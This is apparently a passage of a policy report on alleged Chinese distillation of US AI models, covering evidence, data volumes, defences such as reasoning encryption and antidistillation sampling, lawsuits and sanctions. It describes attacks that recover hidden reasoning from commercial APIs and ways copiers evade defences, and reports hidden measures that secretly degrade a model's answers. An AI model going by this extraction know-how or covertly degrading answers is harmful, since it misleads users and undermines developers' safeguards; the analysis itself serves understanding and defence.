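No outside body has verified Anthropic's counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, describes them as allegations by the provider in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version of an October 2026 report. The report gives a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges but notes that the four companies' figures add up to 45.35 million. The difference seems to come from rounding, since the headline total equals 28.8 million plus the "over 16 million" in Anthropic's February post. This small discrepancy shows how completely the SCSP report relies on Anthropic for its numbers.

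Anthropic said it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available to everyone concerned, but it published only its conclusions, a short description of its methods and one prompt resembling those it had seen. Withholding the rest is reasonable, because customers' requests are private and a detailed account would help the copiers avoid detection. An independent auditor could still examine a sample of the records in confidence and report how many exchanges Anthropic had classified correctly.

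Anthropic also has a political interest here. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported. It sent the June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee shortly before a hearing on AI. This interest does not make the accusations false. OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of distillation, and Google reported similar activity against Gemini. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

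The security agencies' advisory could have provided independent confirmation, but its section on DeepSeek contains an obvious mistake. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after mid-2025, too late to help train the original V3, released in December 2024, or R1, released in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly came out before R1. "GPT-4 Mini" might refer to GPT-4o mini, which also came out before R1.

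Some of the listed models could have contributed to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. But the agencies describe R1 as the model released in early 2025, and the later updates don't explain why GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 is listed unless the campaign continued past the agencies' own end date. Perhaps somebody combined lists from different periods. The mistake is in version 1.0 of the advisory, dated September 2026.

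The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to train on its answers. None of this disproves the broader accusation, and the agencies may have classified evidence. But readers can't check most of the advisory, and the rest is careless.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek's own report on V3 excluded earlier research and experiments from it. But DeepSeek probably paid very little for Claude's answers. Even at 25,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic detected would cost about $56,000 at $15 per million tokens. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what American developers spent on creating the abilities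 that DeepSeek copied, though DeepSeek never bore that cost.

### How China and the companies replied

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as baseless. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the ministry's statement, in which it called distillation a neutral method used throughout the industry and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry said American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

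DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba hadn't immediately responded to Anthropic's accusation in June either. The Alibaba denial that SCSP mentions concerned a separate claim about chip supply. Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, complains in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. That goes a little too far, since the agencies name companies, models and approximate dates, but they published no supporting records.

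The ministry defends distillation in general, which the advisory also accepts as legitimate. The ministry doesn't answer the accusation that Chinese companies used false accounts and relays to get around restrictions. An American developer that trains on a Chinese open-weight model usually has permission to do so, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it.

Elon Musk's xAI is a better example of a double standard. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The agencies name Grok among the victims of distillation but don't mention his admission. Computer Weekly objects more broadly that American developers trained on other people's work without permission and now complain when others do the same to them. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google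 how their conduct differed from distillation and had received no answer by publication.

### How much data the campaigns collected

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data because exchanges vary so much in length. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. It assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is reasonable for long answers with a lot of reasoning.

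Lambert's estimate may be much too high for agents. An agent usually resends the record of its work at every step, so a count of all tokens includes the same text many times. If each step adds only 1,000 new tokens, the useful data is a tenth of Lambert's lower figure or less.

| Company | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |
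| MiniMax | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |

The natural comparison is the data developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for this stage of R1's training. Lambert's team used 20 billion for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and he thinks ten times as much would have been very reasonable.

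By either standard, Alibaba and MiniMax collected enough to matter. Even under the lowest assumption, MiniMax's answers would be twice the size of R1's fine-tuning set, and Alibaba's more than four times its size. Moonshot's total could be anywhere from half to 13 times the size of that set.

CNAS claims that the tokens in Anthropic's February report would exceed the R1 set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. Dividing Lambert's estimate equally gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 set, or roughly one order of magnitude. The actual split was unequal, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

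Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought it was probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. On his assumptions, though, DeepSeek collected between a quarter and nearly 60 percent as many tokens from Claude as it had used to fine-tune R1. That would be substantial if they were all good training examples, but some were grades and rewritten political questions. Lambert is probably right that DeepSeek gained little from Claude, but that doesn't count whatever it took from OpenAI.

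These totals cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected. CNAS thinks the real volume across all American developers is far larger, which is plausible but impossible to measure from the detected campaigns. The totals also count everything the companies collected, whether or not they trained on it. Researchers building an open distillation dataset found that choosing questions carefully could matter more than variety, so a developer might discard most of what it collected.

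### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, not a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication, but a large campaign can still produce a small part of a model. The advisory doesn't adequately support the conclusion, because it neither compares the copied data with everything else that went into training nor shows how much worse the models would be without it.

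CNAS makes the better argument that companies with good engineers in a ruthless market would be unlikely to go to such trouble for nothing. That suggests they expect to benefit, but the answers are so cheap that the benefit needn't be large. At $15 per million tokens, even 720 billion tokens would cost Alibaba $10.8 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Hiding the campaign adds to the cost, though transfer stations already exist to do that work.

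CNAS also cites Chinese insiders. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said the country's AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer seemed to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. These remarks are consistent with the accusations but don't show how much the shortcuts help. CNAS wants sanctions on companies that distil American models and argues that policymakers should act before they have complete information.

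Lambert accepts that copying can produce large gains in a particular skill, especially when a developer doesn't yet have its own way to train that skill. He considered Claude's outputs unusually valuable for training agents in early 2026. But he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after the first stage of training. He builds open models and uses synthetic data himself, so he knows the practical difficulties well and has some reason to want looser rules.

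Lambert's strongest reason is reinforcement learning. Generating the model's own attempts takes most of the computing, and a developer can't have Claude generate them. Lambert says the published research of Chinese developers shows that they excel at this stage. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which could in principle help with reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks DeepSeek's access was too scattered to supply grades during a live training run.

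CNAS replies that the stages reinforce each other. A model that has first studied better examples can solve more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. To illustrate with invented success rates, suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns only when one succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the model will solve about 1.6 percent of the problems. If training on Claude's answers raises that chance to 5 percent, it will solve about 56 percent. A fairly small amount of copied data could therefore make early reinforcement learning far more productive.

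But a developer can get that first improvement without Claude. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 without any example traces, and a Chinese developer can now learn from its own earlier models or from a competitor's open-weight model. Both sides could be right, because distillation might save a developer months of work that it could have done without American help.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, reaches a similar conclusion after visiting most of China's leading AI developers. He found no Chinese equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write and check training examples. One team told him it had tried local suppliers and found their work too unreliable to use. Xu thinks independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax copy American models to fill this gap, whereas large technology companies can use data from their other businesses.

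CNAS also cites China's weak data industry as evidence that the country's developers depend on distillation. Xu expects that if they lost access to American models, their demand for data would soon build up the industry, because the business is low-margin and easy to enter. Both may be right, since CNAS is describing what developers do now and Xu is predicting how they would adapt. But his forecast is untested, and the poor quality he heard about suggests that the industry could take longer to develop than he expects.

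The accusation against Alibaba undermines another part of Xu's argument. He wrote that if Anthropic had caught one of the big technology companies, it would have said so publicly. Alibaba is one of those companies, and Anthropic accuses it of the largest campaign so far, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. If Anthropic is right, a big company with plenty of its own data still found Claude's answers worth collecting. Shopping records and customer conversations may be little help in training a programming agent.

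In her April testimony, Toner judged that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. She testified before Anthropic accused Alibaba and before the agencies published their advisory. The new accusations make a substantial benefit more likely, especially in coding and agents, but they don't support calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development.

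Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September, telling an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert had already given a counterexample. He believes that one version of Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student model with better data or further training can pass its teacher, though Lambert thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to overtake American ones this way.

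### What would separate copying from independent progress

The cleanest way to measure how much the copied data helped would be to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without it. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because it would require a Chinese developer's unfinished model, its private training data and the copied answers, which are scattered among several American companies. Each large run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments can show how much distillation helps in principle, but their results may not hold at full scale or for newer methods.

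Test scores can't show how much distillation helped either. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. That is what one would expect if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but a company with limited computing power might also choose to work on programming because customers pay for it.

The timing of China's progress is only slightly more informative. SCSP's chart suggests that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed sharply between September 2023 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then widened somewhat by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, perhaps earlier, so copying could have contributed to R1. But the gap grew during 2025 while the alleged campaigns continued, so copying was not enough to keep Chinese models as close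 as R1 had brought them, though the gap might have widened more without it. SCSP warns that converging scores don't establish a cause.

Comparing the companies gives only weak evidence against the theory that Claude's answers were the main cause of their models' improvement. If the theory were right, the companies that used Claude most should have improved the most. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot in Anthropic's February report, yet Engadget describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one of the most advanced Chinese models. However, K3 came out months after Anthropic counted those exchanges, and Moonshot may have collected much more by then, including from other American developers.

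Researchers could learn more if an American developer blocked one company for a year while that company's competitors kept their access. If the blocked company fell behind in the skills it had been copying, distillation was probably important. The test would be imperfect, because the company could still train on a Chinese open-weight model whose developer had already distilled Claude.

The best evidence of how much distillation helped is probably in the accused companies' own files, because AI developers routinely compare versions of a model trained on different data to decide which data to keep. A record of Kimi K3's scores before and after Moonshot added Claude's answers to the training data would settle much of the question, and it might become public through a lawsuit or a former employee.

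## Technical and legal defences against distillation

A closed developer can't stop copying altogether, because it has to send its customers answers that a copier can train on. But it can make copying slower and more expensive. Most defences also burden honest customers, because the developer often can't tell them from copiers at first.

### Identity checks and regional blocks

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in February it reported that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers exploited most. The relays replace banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security.

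Identity checks can still raise a copier's costs, but how much depends heavily on how quickly the developer catches each account. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, each account handled about 1,150 exchanges on average. If a relay paid $20 for each false identity (an invented price), the checks would add 1.7 cents per exchange. This would be a minor expense, since a 2,000-token answer from Fable 5.2 costs 8 cents. But if Anthropic caught each account after 100 exchanges, the same $20 would add 20 cents per exchange and more than triple the cost.

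Honest customers have to submit personal documents and wait for approval. The regional block also shuts out programmers in China who have no interest in copying Claude.

### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

Developers use classifiers to look for signs of copying in incoming requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and individual accounts that send as many requests as a large company. A start-up that has just launched a popular app could show all of these patterns too.

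Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest customers if copiers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and a classifier catches 95 percent of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest customers. Among a million accounts, it will catch 95 of the 100 copiers and flag about 1,000 honest customers, roughly ten for each copier caught. The table shows how the result changes if copiers are more common.

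| Abusive accounts | Copiers caught per million accounts | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

A developer can therefore make far fewer mistakes by applying the detector only where copiers are concentrated. Anthropic did something similar in August, when it introduced new API restrictions for new accounts first because it saw the most distillation there.

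It can also check the flagged accounts a second time. If the second check were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about 90 copiers and one honest customer would remain in the first row. But the errors are probably related. A university group that tests Claude with thousands of similar questions might look like a copier to both checks.

Anthropic says its current classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If that is a share of requests rather than accounts, a company that sends 50,000 honest requests a day could have up to 50 of them blocked. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the classifier works in two stages, and that Anthropic limits persistent abusers' usage and bills them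 for blocked requests. An honest customer whom the classifier repeatedly misjudged might therefore have to pay for answers it never received.

### Hiding the reasoning

Because reasoning traces are valuable training data, OpenAI and Anthropic return only a summary of them. Anthropic says it still bills Claude's reasoning tokens as output, even when it doesn't return the text. Customers therefore pay for reasoning they can't inspect, and programmers have less information to work out why Claude made a mistake.

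Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning may not protect much against distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a student model on reasoning reconstructed from summaries. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as a student trained on the full traces, and both did better than one that had not learned from the teacher. A serious competitor would do the reinforcement learning anyway, so a test that stops before that stage may overstate the defence's strength.

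Anthropic also encrypts Claude's full reasoning and gives the encrypted text to the customer, whose software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover encrypted reasoning from commercial services.

The restrictions Anthropic introduced on 31 August make this harder by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer has changed the earlier messages, instructions or tools, the API returns an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this check now applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since that date on four other models. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, which makes it harder for a copier to move its collected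 conversations to a new account after a ban.

Many ordinary programs also edit earlier parts of a conversation. They may update the current time in the instructions, delete an old reminder, or summarise the oldest messages to save space while keeping the newest. Anthropic has published replacements for most of these edits, but programmers must either rewrite their software to use them or let the API discard the affected reasoning, which may increase output tokens considerably. If an agent had to repeat 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 50 steps, the task would cost an extra $4 at Fable 5.2's price.

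In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI tested its own safeguards with automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about 500 attempts to recover one reasoning trace, instead of about two. If each attempt cost 8 cents, a trace would cost $40 instead of 15 cents.

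That would be a very large improvement, but both rates are averages, and a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. OpenAI also ran the test itself. The test measured only the recovery of hidden reasoning, not how much a rival could learn from the answers and summaries that every customer receives.

### What Anthropic's 99 percent measures

On 12 October, Anthropic said "early evidence" suggested that its new methods had cut the data copiers harvested to distil Claude by "around 90 to 99%" (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

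The Straits Times quotes a more specific version of the claim, that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens" than before. That matches the percentages exactly, so Anthropic was probably counting only reasoning, not everything distillers took. A company that can no longer get Claude's reasoning can still buy finished answers, which contain less information but are useful. The claim is also about how much data distillers collected, and a student model's abilities may fall much less than the amount of data it trains on.

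If a campaign had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90 percent reduction, the low end of the range, would leave it with 10 billion, more than Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99 percent reduction, the high end, would leave 1 billion.

Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. Suppose it used to detect 100 of 120 units of copying and now detects 5 of 35. It would measure a fall of 95 percent, although copying actually fell by 71 percent. New defences make this error more likely because they give copiers a reason to switch to methods the developer isn't monitoring.

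The Tribune reports that, to achieve the reduction, Anthropic banned or blocked networks that would have brought in significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Fable 5.2's prices, each trillion tokens would be worth $8 million if all were input and $40 million if all were output. The lost revenue makes it more believable that Anthropic blocked a lot of traffic, but it doesn't confirm the percentage reduction. An outside team could run a test like OpenAI's on Claude without seeing any customer's data, and the result would be easier to trust than either company's own figures.

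### Watermarks

A watermark may help to prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, the developer uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as "green" for each word the model generates, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words, a change readers shouldn't notice. Anyone with the key can then count the green words. If 130 out of 200 are green when chance would give about 100, the text almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

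A student model that trains on such text may acquire a weak version of the same preference. If it picked green words 50.5 percent of the time instead of 50, nobody could tell from a single page, but over a million words the excess would be ten standard deviations, far too large to be chance. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) classes watermarks as a way to identify copying after the fact, and notes that an attacker would then also have to avoid detection.

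A copier could weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Even a clear watermark in a student model wouldn't show how its developer had obtained the text. People post Claude's answers online, and a company that collected them there might never have opened an account with Anthropic.

### Answers altered to be poor training data

Some researchers have tried to make answers that are useful to read but bad to learn from. In antidistillation sampling, the developer changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token:

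pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T + λdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T + λdⱼ)

This is the formula for ordinary token probabilities with one extra term. In that term, dᵢ is an estimate of how much token i would damage a student trained on it, and λ sets how strongly the teacher's probabilities are weighted towards damaging tokens. If λ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary probabilities.

The developer doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so it estimates d using its own small model as a stand-in. It compares this model with a version adjusted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the adjusted version assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would probably push a student in the same direction.

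In the earlier example, the teacher wrote "cup" 87 percent of the time and "mug" 12 percent. If λd were 1 for "mug" and 0 for the other words, those figures would become 72 and 27 percent. The customer would also see the less suitable word more often, and a long solution contains thousands of such choices.

Libon and colleagues report that, at moderate settings, antidistillation sampling reduces a student's accuracy on school maths problems by about 40 percent and the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent. A teacher that usually solved 90 problems out of 100 would solve about 70. Few customers would pay $40 per million tokens for a model weakened this much, so a developer could realistically use this method only on customers it suspected of distillation.

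How much accuracy the student loses also depends on how much effort the copier makes. The original test assumed that the copier would ask each question once and train on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 questions, but cleaned up the damaged traces before training. This needed no extra requests or knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy significantly. They also argue that a realistic copier could ask the same question several times, or use an API feature that lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic removed that feature from its newer models.

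### Degrading answers in secret

The security agencies' September advisory recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copiers gain less. The copier doesn't immediately know it has to open a new account, as it would after a ban, and may even waste computing power training on the bad data.

This would be reasonable if developers could identify copiers with near certainty. But with the detector in the first row of the table, about ten honest customers would get worse answers for each copier who did. The honest customers would also be less likely to notice. The advisory describes copiers who use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and a hospital or a small software company probably has no such checks.

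At least one developer already appears to give some users false information to hinder distillation. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code contained a measure that silently adds descriptions of made-up tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who trained a model on the resulting outputs might teach it to call tools that don't exist.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests how customers react when they find out about hidden restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the model's system card, the technical document published with it, the day after the launch in June (Willison, 2026). According to the card, users would see when Anthropic intervened over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation attempts, but would not be told when it intervened over the development of frontier language models. In those cases, Fable would keep answering,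 but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Silicon Canals lists the work that triggered the limits, including preparing data for a model's first stage of training, building systems to train models on many computers, and writing low-level software for certain unusual chips.

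Some press accounts blurred the distinction between the hidden and visible safeguards. OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* lists distillation among the restricted areas when describing the hidden limits, but according to the system card's wording, the safeguards against distillation were visible. Anthropic justified the hidden limits by citing the danger of AI speeding up its own development, a rationale that Willison thought sounded like science fiction. Whatever the motive, the hidden limits would also have hampered Anthropic's competitors.

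Researchers objected. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "shockingly hostile", and Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's reply to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company promised to make such measures visible, even if Fable then refused more requests.

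Visible safeguards annoy people too. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, told his followers that Fable's safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". But a customer who sees a refusal can complain or use another model, while one who gets a secretly worse answer may conclude that its own idea didn't work. Three months after Anthropic's apology, the agencies were recommending secretly worse answers for suspected copiers.

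### Suing a copier

Breach of contract looks like the simplest claim, because developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. But while the transfer station accepted those terms, the company that ended up with the data may not have. Someone who buys chat logs from an ordinary user may never have agreed to them either. The developer also has to prove its losses, which is harder because the copier usually paid for the answers through somebody's account.

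A court might also refuse to enforce contract terms that serve as a substitute for copyright. In 2024, Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, held that the social network X could not use its terms to stop the data company Bright Data from copying posts that belonged to X's users. Developers would reply that anyone could view those posts, whereas Claude's answers come from a paid service with restricted access.

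The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself violate the Act. A genuine customer who trained a model on Claude's answers therefore probably would not break this law. The Act is more likely to apply to a customer who returns under a false name after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Just Security suggests that the Act may suit the distillation campaigns better than trade-secret law, because the copiers used fraudulent credentials.

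A trade secret has to be secret, and a developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers collected on a large scale could qualify. Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate because the developer actively conceals it. Encryption may therefore help a developer in court even if somebody eventually breaks it. Competitors may legally study a product they bought to work out how it was made, but they may not obtain secrets by misrepresentation, so the false accounts would again be important.

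Copyright is probably the weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and most of Claude's answers don't have one. If a customer contributed enough to an answer to qualify as its author, the customer would own the copyright. Even if the developer owned it, the copier could cite Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use. The developer could reply that the copier was building a direct competitor, as Ross Intelligence did when it copied Thomson Reuters, but it would first have to persuade the court that the text was copyrighted.

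These claims are much harder to pursue against a company in China. The developer has to deliver the lawsuit there, convince an American judge that the court has authority over the company, and then collect any damages. Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, so a company with no assets in the United States could ignore one. Alibaba is easier to reach than DeepSeek because it does business in the United States and its shares trade in New York. Relays may also depend on American payment and cloud companies, which courts can order to hand over records.

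A lawsuit would also force the developer to explain how it identified the copier. The defendant could demand the underlying logs, including other customers' conversations, and learn how to avoid detection.

### Sanctions and new laws

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a White House memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. It can guide what those agencies do, but it can't make distillation a crime or give developers a new right to sue.

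In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress make intentional distillation in breach of terms of service a crime. Just Security expects such a law to take time. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would help only indirectly. Chinese developers already use Claude without permission, so the extra licensing paperwork might fall mainly on honest foreign customers.

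Just Security proposes three stages of penalties that the president could impose under existing law:

- The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled technology such as chips. It would normally refuse.
- The president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American models. He could then stop American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the relays and of individual staff.
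- If the copying continued, he would freeze the developers' own assets and ban Americans from dealing with them.

Adding a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List requires little proof. Officials must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. But the department listed Zhipu in January 2025 over its role in military modernisation, and the security agencies accuse it of distilling American models after that. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but it evidently didn't stop the distillation. It may even have encouraged Zhipu to distil, since a company with fewer chips has more reason to save on training.

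Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions. A rule that would automatically extend the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Full sanctions would be harder to avoid, but they would disrupt Western businesses that use Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security argues that sanctions are worth the risk because developers' own defences don't punish copiers. This argument has been weaker since OpenAI and Anthropic announced improvements to their defences in the autumn, though neither company claims to have stopped distillation.

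### Sharing information among rivals

The security agencies want AI developers and cloud companies to compare what they see, because a copier can spread its requests across several of them. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities since at least February.

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but it doesn't generally stop them from warning each other about fraud. Developers can share the IP addresses and payment details of suspicious accounts with little risk. Sharing prices or release plans would be much riskier, as would jointly refusing to serve a particular customer, especially one that hopes to compete with them.

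The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing signs of cyber threats. It excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, although large networks of false accounts probably do more than that. The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it, so a long-term programme can't safely depend on it.

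Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If three developers each wrongly flag a different 0.1 percent of honest customers, and each acts on the others' flags, 0.3 percent of honest customers would lose access to all three companies. In a market with only five closed developers, they might have few alternatives.

### The double-standard objection

Critics say developers that trained on other people's writing are hypocritical to complain about distillation. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", though his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's output.

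Just Security accepts that the developers may have broken websites' terms when collecting data, but argues that distillation is a different case. The copiers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and they work in a rival country whose military can draw on commercial AI. Authors can sue an American developer in an American court, whereas the developer has little hope of suing DeepSeek. Above all, the US government has an interest in keeping advanced AI away from the Chinese military, whether or not Anthropic behaved well.

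That last point is a good argument for government action, but it doesn't support the developers' complaint that copying is unfair. The argument about fraud supports it better, since a developer doesn't need a false identity to read public web pages. That argument is less convincing coming from Anthropic, which downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and settled with the writers only after they sued.

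Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would resolve the inconsistency by allowing both kinds of copying. In a proposal that Willison quoted in July, he called for a US law that makes collecting training data fair use and bars terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. American open-weight developers could then learn from the best closed models, as their Chinese competitors allegedly do already. Thompson considers distillation nearly impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions.

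Thompson is right that the current terms mostly restrain companies that obey them. American start-ups have to worry about lawsuits that transfer stations can ignore. His proposed law wouldn't legalise fake accounts, and it could leave the ban on Chinese companies in place.

The closed developers might do surprisingly well out of the exchange. They would lose a contract term that is hard to enforce abroad and gain protection from copyright claims that could cost them billions of dollars. But they would face more competition from American companies, and could respond by raising prices, hiding more of their models' work or keeping their best models for themselves. Authors would have the most to lose, because developers would no longer need their permission to use their work, and the right to distil models such as Claude would be of little use to them.

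## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

A developer that blocked every distillation campaign could still have its model weights stolen. No closed frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026. But thieves have taken design details, confidential files and customer data, and one group used a restricted model without permission.

### What a thief would get

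Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, rather than the portion of its skills that can be copied through distillation. The developer can interrupt distillation by closing accounts, but it can't withdraw stolen weights or see how the thief uses them.

Safeguards would do little to prevent misuse of stolen weights. A thief would not run the separate classifiers, and could use further training to remove the refusals built into the model. Anyone who stole Fable 5.2 would therefore probably have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5.2.

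According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, someone with a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, to misuse it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Stealing the weights also avoids the cost of training, which RAND's sources put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

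A small team could probably run a stolen model, but serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips. The model may therefore be more useful to an intelligence agency than to a company that wants to sell it. A rival developer could still train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, including all the token probabilities that closed APIs don't provide.

Stolen weights don't include the training data or the know-how for building the next model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so a thief who stole Fable 5 would have fallen behind within five months, though the stolen model would still be just as useful for cyberattacks.

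### Why developers limit outgoing data

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second could transfer that in about 2.2 hours. Capping outgoing data at a lower rate would give the developer much longer to notice the theft.

| Limit on outgoing data, per second | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours |
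| 100 megabits | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits | 9 days |
| 1 megabit | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years |

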